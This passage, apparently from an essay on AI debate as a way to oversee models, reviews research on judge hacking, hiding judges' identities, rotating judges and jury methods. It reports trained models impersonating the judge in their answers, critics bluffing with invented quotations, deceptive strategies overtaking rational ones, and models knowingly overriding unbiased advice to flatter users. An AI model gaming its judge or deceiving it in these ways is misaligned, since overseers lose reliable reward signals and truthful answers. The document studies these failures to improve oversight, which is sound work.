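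Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could make up a different version of the story. In a debate about assisted dying, debaters can quote statistics and laws, but quotations can't settle how much weight autonomy deserves.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran selection for longer, over 20 generations. They wrote 35 prompts, five for each of seven debating styles such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal, and had the prompts compete over questions about stories. After each round they dropped the weaker half within each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. Prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as prompts selected for helping the judge find the truth, and the gap between their accuracy on old and new questions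 was up to 13.94% smaller.

In the example run that the paper charts, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. This is one run with a small model, and judges were still more accurate with higher-rated strategies. Even so, the late shift toward deception is a reason for concern about long training runs. Good arguments may be the easiest way to win at first, and a debater may start exploiting the judge's weaknesses only after it has run out of good arguments.

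### Training debaters against one weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the debaters' parameters, using a larger Gemini 2.5 model as solver and critic and a smaller one as the fixed judge. When the solver trained alone, it learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

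With a critic, the solver did not develop this habit, and its accuracy held up for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, while training on the answer key itself reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answer key. The researchers consider the stability more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

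The critic's behavior is less encouraging. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it got more reward by winning, and it ended up attacking solutions just as a critic told to attack did. Some of its attacks identified steps the solver had skipped, and others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to bluff. It invented quotations, claimed that the solver had misread the question, and wrote in capitals. Allowing the solver a rebuttal made up for much of the damage, though the solver then used capitals and accusations too. All this happened with a limit on critique length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players. In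 similar experiments by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate while the critic won with spurious objections.

The win rate may not show any of this, since one model plays both sides and both can get better or worse together. In the invented example, once both debaters cite scripture to Ruth, neither gains from it, so the win rate returns to 50%. Kenton and colleagues tracked learning by pitting each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. A developer could use the same method to check whether a habit such as citing scripture has started to win debates.

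### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the model it supervises. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this gap matters or only the judge's quality. Wang trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics, without debates. A fixed LLM judge read each solution without an answer key, and its confidence that the answer was correct became the reward. Wang tested 12 model-judge pairings.

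Wang's measure of hacking is the fooled fraction:

fooled fraction = (share of wrong answers accepted now − share at the start) ÷ (1 − share at the start)

A judge with 3 billion parameters accepted 26.5% of the smaller model's wrong answers at the start of training and about 86% late in training. The fooled fraction, which is this increase divided by the largest possible increase, is (0.86 − 0.265) ÷ 0.735 = 0.81. Over training, the share of the model's test answers that this judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%.

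Wang measured each judge's initial skill by how often it scored a right answer above a wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, more skilled judges tended to end up less fooled (correlation −0.69). Within a family of models, larger judges were also fooled less, but size did not explain the differences between families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters finished with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

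The evidence on speed is weaker. If the gap between judge and model determined how quickly the model learned to fool the judge, a judge far ahead of the model should take longer to fool than one only slightly ahead. The main comparison showed the opposite. The judge with the larger lead was half fooled after about 26 training steps, while the better judge, which had a smaller lead, was half fooled after about 90. But 12 pairings are too few to tell whether the gap or the judge's own ability determines the speed, and only one pairing included a judge smaller than the model.

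Some of what the models learned was specific to their judge. Wrong answers that fooled a Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters hardly fooled a Llama judge, though those that fooled Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters partly worked on it. Models trained against a Llama judge also began to introduce their final answers with a phrase common in Llama's writing. This resembles picking up a labeler's quirk, though the labeler here is a language model. Most of the successful wrong answers, however, were ordinary, such as a fluent solution that added 5, 8 and 28 correctly until the last line and then gave 31 instead of 41.

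### What a single fixed judge leaves untested

In the training experiments by Google DeepMind and Wang, one fixed LLM judge scored every answer in a run, and the questions were in mathematics. This is the right way to measure judge hacking, because the answer key shows when the judge is wrong. But with only one judge, the experiments can't distinguish a bias that labelers share from one labeler's quirk, and a policy gains nothing by learning to adapt its answers to different judges.

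Their lessons are also hard to apply to questions of value. Wang's finding favors choosing a judge that is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but nobody can measure that ability on assisted dying. A developer could measure a judge's consistency, but Ruth may be perfectly consistent. Kenton and colleagues themselves warn that without an objective answer, an LLM judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments.

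A direct test of premise 4 would need several judges with different known values and two training runs that differ only in how judges are assigned. In one run, a single judge would decide most of the ethics debates, and in the other the developer would assign judges at random, the simplest way to diversify them. If the first debater's speeches on ethics moved toward its main judge's values and the second's did not, the topic would have served as a cue to who was judging. If both debaters kept arguing from the evidence on safeguards, premise 4 would look much weaker, at least for debates in which the judge never speaks. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.

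## Hiding the judge's identity

Blinding means withholding the judge's identity and traits from the debaters. It removes the cues a developer knows about and controls, such as a name, a profile or a stated religion. But hiding Ruth's name would not have stopped the debater from citing scripture in ethics debates, because she judged nearly all of them.

The nearest thing to a test of blinding in debate, a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, gave a good result. Without a description of the judge, the models rarely gave up the side they had favored. But those models chose a side before the judge had written anything, and nobody trained them on its verdicts, so leaving out the description removed almost everything they could have known about the judge. A debater trained on real judges for months would have more information to use.

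### What a blinded debater can still see

A residual channel is a cue about the judge that remains after blinding. A developer who runs debates on assisted dying would probably have to deal with six such channels.

| Residual channel | How it could reveal the judge | How a developer could narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's questions | A judge asks whether a life is ours to end | Fix the questions in advance, or have someone else ask them |
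| Topic assignment | One devout judge decides most ethics debates | Assign judges at random |
| Language and timing | A judge writes in Polish, or never replies between Friday evening and Saturday night | Translate everything into one language and deliver messages on a schedule |
| Stable pseudonyms | "Judge 14" mentioned church in three earlier debates | Give the judge a new label in every debate |
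| Verdicts used in training | Appeals to faith keep winning in debates that share some visible feature | Remove the feature, or mix judges within it |
| The known make-up of the pool | The developer recruits its judges at a religious university | Recruit more widely |

If a judge keeps the same pseudonym, a debater can combine weak cues from several debates. In the earlier example, a judge who called a grandmother's long life "a blessing" was 1.5 times as likely to be religious as secular. If Judge 14 makes one such remark in each of five debates, and the remarks are independent, the odds that the judge is religious rise from even to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. If the judge gets a new label in each debate, the debater starts from even odds every time.

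Giving judges new labels helps less if they write a lot. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched pseudonymous accounts that belonged to the same person. A language model extracted identifying details from each account's posts, such as interests, writing style and facts the person accidentally revealed. A program searched for accounts with similar details, and a model compared the closest candidates and reported a match only when it was confident enough. In the best result, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without language models found almost none. One test split individual users' Reddit histories into earlier and later parts, which is much like a judge returning under a new label.

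The same team gave an AI agent with web search partly redacted interviews in which scientists discussed their work. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists, named 9 correctly as far as the team could tell, and got 2 wrong.

A scientist describing a research project reveals much more about themselves than a judge asking about safeguards does, and most of the accounts studied were easier to match than typical ones. When the researchers tried to link Reddit users across movie forums at 99% precision, they found only 2.8% of the true matches. A judge who only picks winners is probably safe from this kind of linking.

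Even if a debater sees nothing about its judge during a debate, training verdicts can still influence it, because each one changes its parameters. If the developer assigns judges at random, as Ruth's case suggested, the debater may still pick up quirks, but it can't use them with one judge and not with another.

The make-up of the judge pool matters even if each judge's identity is perfectly hidden. Suppose 70% of the judges in the running example are religious. The religious appeal to compassion wins 65% of debates overall, against 60% for the evidence on safeguards. A debater that knows the pool's make-up, or has trained on judges from it, will appeal to faith in every debate, even with no cues about who is judging.

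### How much a cue can be worth

It is hard to remove every cue to the judge's identity, so it helps to know how much a debater could gain from one that remains. That gain has a limit, which depends only on how far the cue shifts the debater's estimate of who is judging.

Fix the question, the debater's side and the opponent's behavior. Let J be the judge's type, such as religious or secular, and let P(J) be the share of each type in the pool. Let w(a, j) be the probability that argument a wins before a judge of type j. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give to each type:

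TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|

It is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they have no type in common. The limit then takes five steps.

1. Without a cue, the debater's best choice is the argument that wins most often on average over the pool. Call that average W.
2. With cue c, the debater's estimate of the judge becomes P(J|c). It picks the argument that does best under this estimate, which we can call a(c).
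3. If the debater used a(c) on the whole pool, it would win at most W, because W is the best that any single argument can do there.
4. Moving from the whole pool to the judges who produce cue c changes the average win rate of a(c) by at most TV(P(J|c), P(J)). This holds because w is never less than 0 or more than 1.
5. So the debater wins with probability at most W + TV(P(J|c), P(J)) when it sees c. Averaging over all the cues it might see gives the result.

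gain from the cue ≤ average over C of TV(P(J|C), P(J))

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts this into information. Mutual information, written I(J;C), measures how much the cue reveals about the judge's type on average. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms,

gain from the cue ≤ √(I(J;C) ÷ 2)

If two types of judge are equally common and a debater guesses the type with accuracy *a*, its probability goes from 50% to *a* for one type and from 50% to 1 − *a* for the other. The total variation distance between its probabilities before and after the guess is therefore *a* − 0.5. In the running example, the debater tailors its argument only when *a* is above 0.6, and otherwise makes the safeguards argument.

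| Accuracy of the guess | Limit on the gain | Tailored appeal wins | Actual gain over safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 0.575 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 65% | 0.15 | 0.625 | 0.025 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.700 | 0.10 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.20 |

The actual gains are well below the limit because a debater can reach the limit only with appeals that always win before one type of judge and always lose before the other. Here each appeal's chance of winning differs by at most 0.5 between the two types, so step 4 can use half the distance, and the limit at 80% accuracy falls from 0.30 to 0.15. A developer could estimate this difference for real arguments by showing the same transcripts to judges of both types.

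Most single cues help the debater very little. In the earlier example, 9% of religious judges and 6% of secular ones would write the remark about a blessing. The average distance is half of that three-point difference, so the remark adds at most 1.5 percentage points to the debater's win rate, mainly because so few judges write it.

The information version of the limit is looser but easier to use with several channels. A cue that allows 65% accuracy carries about 0.046 nats. If four such cues are independent once the judge's type is known, together they carry at most 0.18 nats. This fourfold increase in information only doubles the limit, from 0.15 to 0.30.

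A debater's average accuracy in identifying the judge limits how much it can gain from tailoring, but doesn't determine the actual gain. As the earlier example of selective tailoring showed, a few judges who reveal a lot about their identity can matter more than many who reveal a little.

The limit doesn't account for biases that all judges share, because it compares the debater with the best untailored argument, which may already exploit such a bias. The manipulative styles that Liu and colleagues tested needed no information about any judge, so hiding the judge's identity would not prevent them. Liu and colleagues suggest changing what judges do instead, for example by asking them to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they choose a winner, but they have not yet tested this in AI debates.

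The limit also does not cover a lopsided pool or an uneven assignment of topics, because both change P(J) itself for a given question. It assumes a fixed opponent, but if both debaters see the cue, the opponent can use it too, and the first debater may gain nothing.

Probably the most important catch is that *a* has to be the accuracy of the best possible guesser. If a developer asks some model to guess the judge's religion and it is right 55% of the time, the developer has learned only that this model gains little from the cues, and the debater may be better at guessing.

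Even with perfect blinding, verdicts would depend on the judge, since judges with different values can disagree about the same debate. But a developer could then attribute the disagreement to the judges rather than to the arguments they heard.

### Telling a debater to ignore what it knows

Sometimes a developer can't easily withhold a cue. For example, if a company uses its chatbot's customers as judges, the model may already have access to their past conversations. The evidence suggests that telling the model to disregard those conversations works badly.

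Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 65 yes-or-no scenarios, such as whether to approve someone's loan. They varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts, and also wrote a version of each scenario that mentioned neither. They used the model's answer to that version as the blinded answer, so they could measure exactly how much any other answer differed from it.

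They measured answers by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer for two models, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, and told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
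| The same, and told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, and told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full scenario and a redacted one, and told to consider only the redacted one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. But the instructions also shrank some of the average differences between groups, so a developer who checked only those averages might have thought the instructions were working.

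Christian and Mazor found that it helped to have a fresh copy of the model answer the redacted scenario and let the original model read that answer before deciding. The original's decisions then came closer to the blinded answers than they had with no instruction, and neither model significantly favored any group.

The same method worked less well against sycophancy. The researchers wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Each prompt contained both people's full accounts, and only their order and which one the user called "my side" varied. Both models sided heavily with the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user. A debater told not to pander might similarly overcorrect and avoid good arguments because they suit the judge.

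When the blinded copy saw only labels such as "Person D", the original models mostly accepted its decision, but they did so more often when it favored the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of decisions that favored the user and 76% of those that didn't, while Qwen accepted 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen an unbiased answer and overrode it.

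A debater has a stronger motive to override its copy's advice, because its reward depends on winning. If a developer used this method in debate, the copy that hasn't seen the judge's details should write the speech itself, rather than advise a copy that has seen them. The developer also shouldn't let the debater redact those details itself. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen left gendered pronouns in 78% of the requests it sent to its copy, and GPT-4.1 left them in 33%.

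Both models are old, and the experiments measured one-word decisions about race, gender and disputes. Nobody seems to have tested whether a debater told to ignore a judge's religion would still choose religious arguments. The effect would probably go in the same direction, though, because an unwanted influence has more chances to show up in a choice among forty arguments than in a choice between yes and no.

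### Rewriting the judge's words

If judges write to the debaters, another program can rewrite their messages first. Deleting names and places does almost nothing to hide the judge's identity. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) tested several methods on SynthPAI, the collection of comments by invented people mentioned earlier. A strong language model, GLM-5, read each rewritten comment and guessed the writer's attributes from the same list of eight. The texts in the harder set reveal these attributes through context instead of stating them. Meaning preserved is a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well the rewritten comments in the main set kept the original content.

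| Method | Correct guesses, main set | Correct guesses, harder set | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 62.0% | 78.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's tool for removing identifying details | 61.0% | 73.4% | 0.94 |
| Repeated rewriting by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 45.4% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26.0% | 37.9% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 19.5% | 33.2% | 0.42 |

In the Claude method, the model alternates between guessing the writer's attributes and editing out whatever gave them away. GRASP trains a small model to do the rewriting. It rewards the model mainly for text that a frozen copy of the model can't use to guess confidently about the writer, and less for keeping the text readable and faithful.

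In one failed version of GRASP, the reward penalized only correct guesses, so the rewriting model learned to disguise the clues just enough to mislead the frozen copy instead of removing them. GLM-5 could still use the disguised clues. On the harder set it guessed 43.0% of attributes correctly, compared with 37.7% when the reward penalized any confident guess. A developer who tests for leaks with a weak guesser could make the same mistake and report a reassuring limit that a stronger debater then exceeds.

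Averages over eight attributes also hide large differences between them. Claude's rewriting cut correct guesses about location from 47% to 9%, which is useful against the language and timing channel. But correct guesses about marital status fell only from 64% to 61%, and those about age from 76% to 61%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that anonymization is especially weak for attributes with few categories, such as gender or income level, because the rewritten text still contains clues an automated attacker can use. The same weakness may apply to whether a judge is religious or secular, since that attribute has only two categories.

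That paper proposes a different defense, which adds a short string, tuned by an optimization program, that makes a model refuse to infer anything about the writer. This may suit people who post in public and don't want strangers to profile them, but it doesn't fit debate very well. A debater has to answer the judge's question, and if the string made it refuse, the judge would get no answer.

There is no good evidence yet on hiding the traits that matter most here. The GRASP paper says its method is untested beyond its eight attributes, which include neither politics nor religion. In the closest result, from Sourati and colleagues, polishing texts with a language model made the writers' moral values somewhat harder to predict. The polishing wasn't meant to hide anything, so a deliberate attempt would presumably do better.

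It would also remove more of the meaning from what the judge writes. The most private version of GRASP lost more than half of the meaning, by the model's own scoring, and a judge may gain little from asking a question that has lost that much. This doesn't matter in static debates, because the debaters never need to see anything the judge writes.

### Courts that hide their judges

Some American appeals courts have hidden judges from advocates for decades, for much the same reason. A federal appeal normally goes to a panel of three judges drawn from a larger court. Lawyers can read everything those judges have published, so they care who is on the panel. Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, a law firm's guide to the thirteen federal appeals courts, lists ten that name the panel between about a week and a month before argument. The Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits don't name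 it in advance.

Lawyers in the Fourth Circuit learn which judges will hear them when they register, at least an hour before the day's first argument, according to the court's *Appellate Procedure Guide* (2025). The Seventh Circuit posts the panel by 9:00 a.m. on the day of argument, according to its *Special Notice to Counsel Who Will Present Oral Argument*. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit told the *National Law Journal* that the court does this because it wants lawyers to prepare "to face the circuit as a whole" (reprinted in *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*, a pair of posts on the law blog The Race to the Bottom). He added that many lawyers still try judge-specific arguments, such as "You wrote the opinion that said…", and the judges have to remind them that opinions speak for the court.

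The D.C. Circuit used to name the panel when it scheduled the argument, before the parties had written their briefs. Harry Edwards, then its chief judge, explained in a 1998 letter quoted by The Race to the Bottom that this was mostly for the parties' convenience. He also thought that some parties might settle to avoid a panel they disliked, and the court was happy to have fewer cases. The court later dropped the practice without explaining why. The D.C. Circuit (2025) now usually posts the panel 30 days before argument, and never earlier. It normally sets the argument date only after the briefs are in, so the lawyers write them without knowing which judges will read them.

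With that change, no federal appeals court names the panel before the briefs are filed. The courts disagree only about how much notice lawyers should get before oral argument. Withholding the judges' names until the briefs are in seems the most useful part of the precedent. A developer could have debaters commit to their arguments before they receive any cue about the judge, and restrict what they can change afterwards.

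Klepper (2013), in *Reflecting on Secrecy in 4th Circuit Panel Composition*, thought that not knowing which judges are on the panel probably leads lawyers to make broader arguments and makes them less likely to aim at two particular judges' votes. But Klepper doubted that this secrecy affects many outcomes, since briefs decide most appeals.

The only study of effects, Jordan's *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication* (2007), examined whether the D.C. Circuit's old practice of announcing panels early led more parties to settle. It found signs of this, but the effect was "far from dramatic". Nobody seems to have compared the arguments lawyers make, or the decisions they get, with and without secrecy about the judges.

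Secrecy also leads lawyers to tailor their arguments to every judge who might hear the case, rather than to the panel. The law firm Holland & Knight (2016) advises anyone arguing in the Seventh Circuit to study all of its judges, because it is impossible to study just the three on the panel. One Maryland advocate, commenting on another of Klepper's posts, described bringing extra opinions to a hearing in case the judge who wrote one of them was there. Klepper suspected that secrecy favors lawyers who appear often, since they can adjust quickly when they see the panel.

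A debater trained on thousands of verdicts from the same pool of judges is like a lawyer who has argued before them every day for years. A lawyer who learns who the judge is an hour before a hearing has little time to rebuild a case, but an AI debater could rewrite its whole argument in seconds. A clue to the judge's identity that arrives just before the last speech is therefore nearly as useful to it as one that arrives at the start.

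### What blinding costs

A debater that doesn't know who the judge is can't give a nurse drug doses and a layperson a plain account of sedation. It has to write something in between, or use up its word limit explaining terms the judge may already know. Lawyers have a similar problem when they don't know their judge in advance. Carlton Fields points out that with advance notice, they can look up the judge's earlier cases and prepare a more nuanced discussion of them. Much of this preparation accommodates what the judge already knows.

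A developer can get some of this back by choosing which cues to let through. Suppose judges may ask for either a plain or a technical debate, so the nurse can still get the doses. If 60% of religious judges and 50% of secular ones ask for plain, then by the limit this choice is worth at most 0.05 to a debater trying to guess the judge's religion. In the running example it doesn't help the debater at all, because a judge who asks for plain language is only 55% likely to be religious, and tailoring helps only above 60%.

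Conflicts of interest are harder to handle when the judge's identity is hidden. A judge of an assisted-dying debate might work for a company that runs hospices. If the debaters knew this, the one it put at a disadvantage could object.

Maryland's second-highest court used to name its three-judge panels on the morning of the hearing. In May 2019, it began to name them at least a week ahead (Associated Press, 2019). Klepper wrote in *Dos and Don'ts* that the main purpose was to improve recusal, the process by which a judge with a conflict steps aside. In the same post, Klepper gives preventing pandering as the traditional justification for secrecy, and warns lawyers that judges hate pandering and that it backfires. The court, now called the Appellate Court of Maryland, still names panels about seven days ahead and asks for recusal motions at least three business days before argument (Appellate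 Court of Maryland, 2025).

Courts can also screen for conflicts without telling the parties who the judges are. In the D.C. Circuit, companies must disclose their parent companies and any public company that owns 10% or more of them. The clerk's office uses information about the parties and their lawyers to avoid assigning a civil case to a judge who would have to step aside. A developer could screen judges in a similar way by having them declare their interests to someone who knows the question and never talks to the debaters.

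This works only if people trust whoever does the screening. The Race to the Bottom points out that panels sometimes change after a case is assigned, because a judge falls ill or has a conflict, and that a replacement could in theory be chosen for their views. Parties who never learned who was on the original panel can't notice the change. A developer that picks the judges for its own debates has at least as much opportunity to do this, and more to gain from a favorable verdict.

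Judges' names should probably stay hidden from the debaters but not from everyone. An outside auditor could keep a log of every judge assignment and replacement from the start. Publishing the log after each debate would let anyone check it, but the names could end up in the next debater's training data, along with whatever those judges have written online.

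## Rotating judges and using panels

A developer who can't hide every cue about a judge can make the cues less useful by using a different judge for each debate, or by having a panel of judges read the same debate and vote. Either way, the debater does best with arguments that suit the group rather than one judge.

### Arguing to a pool

In the running example, appealing to compassion as the judge's faith teaches it wins 80% of debates before religious judges and 30% before secular ones, while the evidence on safeguards wins 60% before both. Rotation favors the evidence if the pool is evenly split between religious and secular judges. If more than 60% of the pool is religious, rotation teaches the debater to appeal to faith before all judges, including secular ones.

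A majority vote exaggerates whatever lead an argument already has. If each of three judges independently votes for a debater with probability *q*, the chance that at least two of them do is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

For the evidence, *q* is 0.6 and the result is about 0.65. For the faith appeal made to three judges drawn at random from a balanced pool, *q* is 0.55 and the result is about 0.57.

The faith appeal becomes a good strategy again if the debater knows that the panel has two religious judges and one secular judge. The debater then wins if both religious judges accept the appeal (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64), or if only one does and the secular judge also accepts it (0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10). The total chance of winning is about 0.74.

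| Who judges | Faith appeal | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One judge from a balanced pool | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| One judge from a pool that is 70% religious | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Majority of three from a balanced pool | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Majority of nine from a balanced pool | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Majority of three from a pool that is 70% religious | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Majority of a panel known to have two religious judges and one secular | 0.74 | 0.65 |

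Half of the three-judge panels drawn from a balanced pool have a religious majority. A debater that always knew which kind of panel it faced, and argued from faith or autonomy to match, would win 78% of debates, 13 points more than by arguing from the evidence. Knowing a single judge's outlook was worth 20 points, so a panel of three removes only about a third of that advantage, and the draw still has to be unpredictable. If religious judges always take the Monday debates, a debater that can see the date can tailor its arguments to them. Even a debater that can't see the date may drift toward the religious judges' preferences if the developer updates it on each Monday's verdicts before the next judges start.

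The pool also has to be balanced, and a developer can only balance it on traits it has thought of. A pool that is half religious may contain hardly anyone who is disabled or over 70, and both groups have something at stake in a law on assisted dying. When recruiting more people is impractical, the developer can weight the verdicts instead. In the pool that is 70% religious, counting each religious judge's verdict 0.71 times and each secular judge's 1.67 times gives the two groups equal weight. But if the secular 30% are only three people, the debater will learn those three people's quirks more strongly, because each of their verdicts counts more than twice as much as a religious judge's.

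Rotation doesn't stop a debater from exploiting tastes that every judge shares. Ruth, Ben and Chloe, the three labelers in the earlier example, were each too impressed by statistics, so rotating them would not have stopped the debater from padding its speeches with numbers.

### Average, majority and worst judge

When judges disagree, the developer has to choose what to reward. Three options are the debater's average win rate across the pool of judges, a panel's majority verdict, and the debater's lowest win rate with any type of judge.

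If panels are random and judges vote independently, rewarding the average vote and rewarding the majority vote favor the same argument, because an argument that wins more often with a random judge also wins more often with a random panel. The two rewards can favor different arguments when the panel's make-up is known. When a debater uses the faith appeal with two religious judges and one secular judge, a 10-point increase in one religious judge's chance of agreeing adds 6.2 points to the debater's win rate, while the same increase for the secular judge adds 3.2 points. If the faith appeal won over each religious judge 95% of the time, the secular judge's 10 points would add less than one point. A debater that is already sure of the majority therefore has little reason to address the minority or avoid insulting it.

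Averaging gives minorities more weight, but only in proportion to their numbers. Suppose 10% of the judges are secular and the rest are religious, and a sneer at unbelievers raises the debater's win rate from 80% to 85% with religious judges but cuts it from 40% to zero with secular judges. The average win rate rises from 76% to 76.5%, so training would reward the sneer.

Rewarding the debater for its win rate with its least favorable judge solves this problem. The evidence on safeguards wins 60% of debates before its least favorable judge and the faith appeal only 30%, so the debater uses the evidence whatever the mix of judges, and the developer doesn't need to know that mix. But a few judges may be almost impossible to persuade, and this reward can give them too much influence. Suppose 2% of judges accept almost no case for assisted dying. The best general argument wins 5% of debates before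 them and 90% before everyone else, while another argument wins 10% before them and 20% before everyone else. The reward favors the second argument, even though it does far worse with 98% of judges.

In the original protocol, the winner gains what the loser loses. Rewarding each debater with its win rate before its own worst judge also means that the rewards no longer add up to one, because one side's worst judge is the other's best. Earlier, when both sides tailored their arguments, the case for permission won 40% before religious judges and 70% before secular ones. Its reward would be 0.4 and its opponent's 0.3, and the missing 0.3 is the gap between the judges. Both debaters could gain by narrowing that gap. This might encourage arguments that people of any outlook can weigh, but it might also encourage both debaters to avoid whatever the judges disagree about, which is most of the subject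 in a debate on assisted dying.

For training, averaging over a balanced and unpredictable pool of judges looks like the least bad of the three options, with a check on each group's win rate to catch arguments like the sneer.

### One transcript for every judge

Showing all the judges on a panel the same transcript itself restricts the debater. If the debater knew the outlook of each of three judges and could send them separate speeches, it would win each vote with probability 0.8 and the majority 90% of the time. If two religious judges and one secular judge all saw the same transcript, its best appeal would win the majority 74% of the time.

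Economists have studied how much it matters whether a persuader must send the same message to everyone in a group of voters. *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities* (2016) describes public messages as the special case of private ones in which everybody receives the same signal. A persuader who can send private messages can therefore always do at least as well as one limited to public messages.

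How much a persuader gains from sending private messages instead of a public one depends on what it needs. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who knows whether a product is good and sends each customer a private recommendation. They find that when each additional buyer is worth more than the last, the sender should make its recommendations to buy as correlated as possible. They also work out exactly when a single public message is optimal and when independent messages are.

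Voting is different, because votes beyond the winning number are wasted. Babichenko and Barman (2017), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion*, mention a lobbyist who needs enough politicians to support a proposal. Each politician has a persuasion level, the highest probability with which the lobbyist can recommend a bad proposal and still have the politician follow the recommendation:

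persuasion level = (chance it is good ÷ chance it is bad) × (gain from backing a good one ÷ loss from backing a bad one)

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a proposal is good one time in three, and each of three politicians gains as much from backing a good proposal as they lose from backing a bad one. Each persuasion level is then ½. With a public message, the lobbyist can get a bad proposal passed half the time. With private messages, it can recommend the bad proposal to exactly two of the three, choosing a different pair each time. Each politician still hears a false recommendation only half the time, but the bad proposal now passes 75% of the time. The politicians vote on their own information and don't compare notes, which they would have to do to notice anything odd.

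Showing every judge the same transcript removes this advantage but doesn't stop a persuader from exploiting differences between judges. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Persuading Voters*, model a politician who designs a study whose results every voter will see. In their first example, voters A, B and C decide on a proposal by simple majority. In each of three equally likely situations, a different voter gains 1.1 from the proposal and the other two each lose 1.

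- With no study, each voter expects to lose 0.3 on average, so all three reject the proposal.
- With a study that reveals the situation, the two losers reject it.
- With a study that only rules out one of the two false situations, the proposal always passes. If the study rules out the situation in which C gains, A and B each have an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1, so they vote yes.

All three voters are worse off on average than they would be without the study, even though everyone saw the same true result. The politician wins a different majority each time by choosing which true information to leave out.

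Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule a politician's study never makes a majority of voters better off. Under unanimity no voter is worse off on average, because the politician needs better information to convince all of them at once. If the voters also agree on which situations make the proposal better or worse, a majority of them prefers any stricter threshold to a simple majority. But a stricter rule can reject proposals that some voters would have liked.

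In the running example, requiring unanimity would change the best argument for the panel of two religious judges and one secular judge from the faith appeal to the evidence. The faith appeal would win all three votes 19% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3) and the evidence 22% (0.6³). But a debate, unlike a vote on a proposal, has no status quo to fall back on when the judges split. If both sides needed all three votes, 72% of the debates in which one side used the evidence would have no winner, and the developer would learn nothing from them. Requiring five votes out of seven would be more practical.

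These models have one persuader and no opponent. In the three-voter example, an opponent who knew the situation could announce it, and the two voters who would lose would then vote no. This is a good reason to expect debate to weaken the tactic when the voters are missing a fact.

### Juries of people

Machine learning developers usually pay several people to label each example, then train on the majority label. This hides disagreement among the raters and favors the largest group over minorities. In the data used in *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments, five to a comment, and any two raters disagreed about 36% of the time on whether a comment was toxic.

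Their system learns to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The developer explicitly chooses the make-up of a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system repeatedly fills the seats with simulated raters of those kinds and reports the median jury's verdict. It also reports how often different juries with the same make-up would have disagreed, and it can find the smallest change in make-up that would reverse a verdict.

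Eighteen moderators of online communities each designed a jury to judge whether comments were toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the data implied, and they changed 14% of the system's decisions.

For debate, the most useful part is the measure of how often the verdict changes when the jury is redrawn. If a case for assisted dying wins before 95% of balanced juries, a developer can be fairly sure that the random choice of jurors didn't decide the verdict. The median protects against errors the system makes about a few jurors, but much less against an error it makes about nearly all of them. Training a debater against simulated jurors would reward it for finding such an error.

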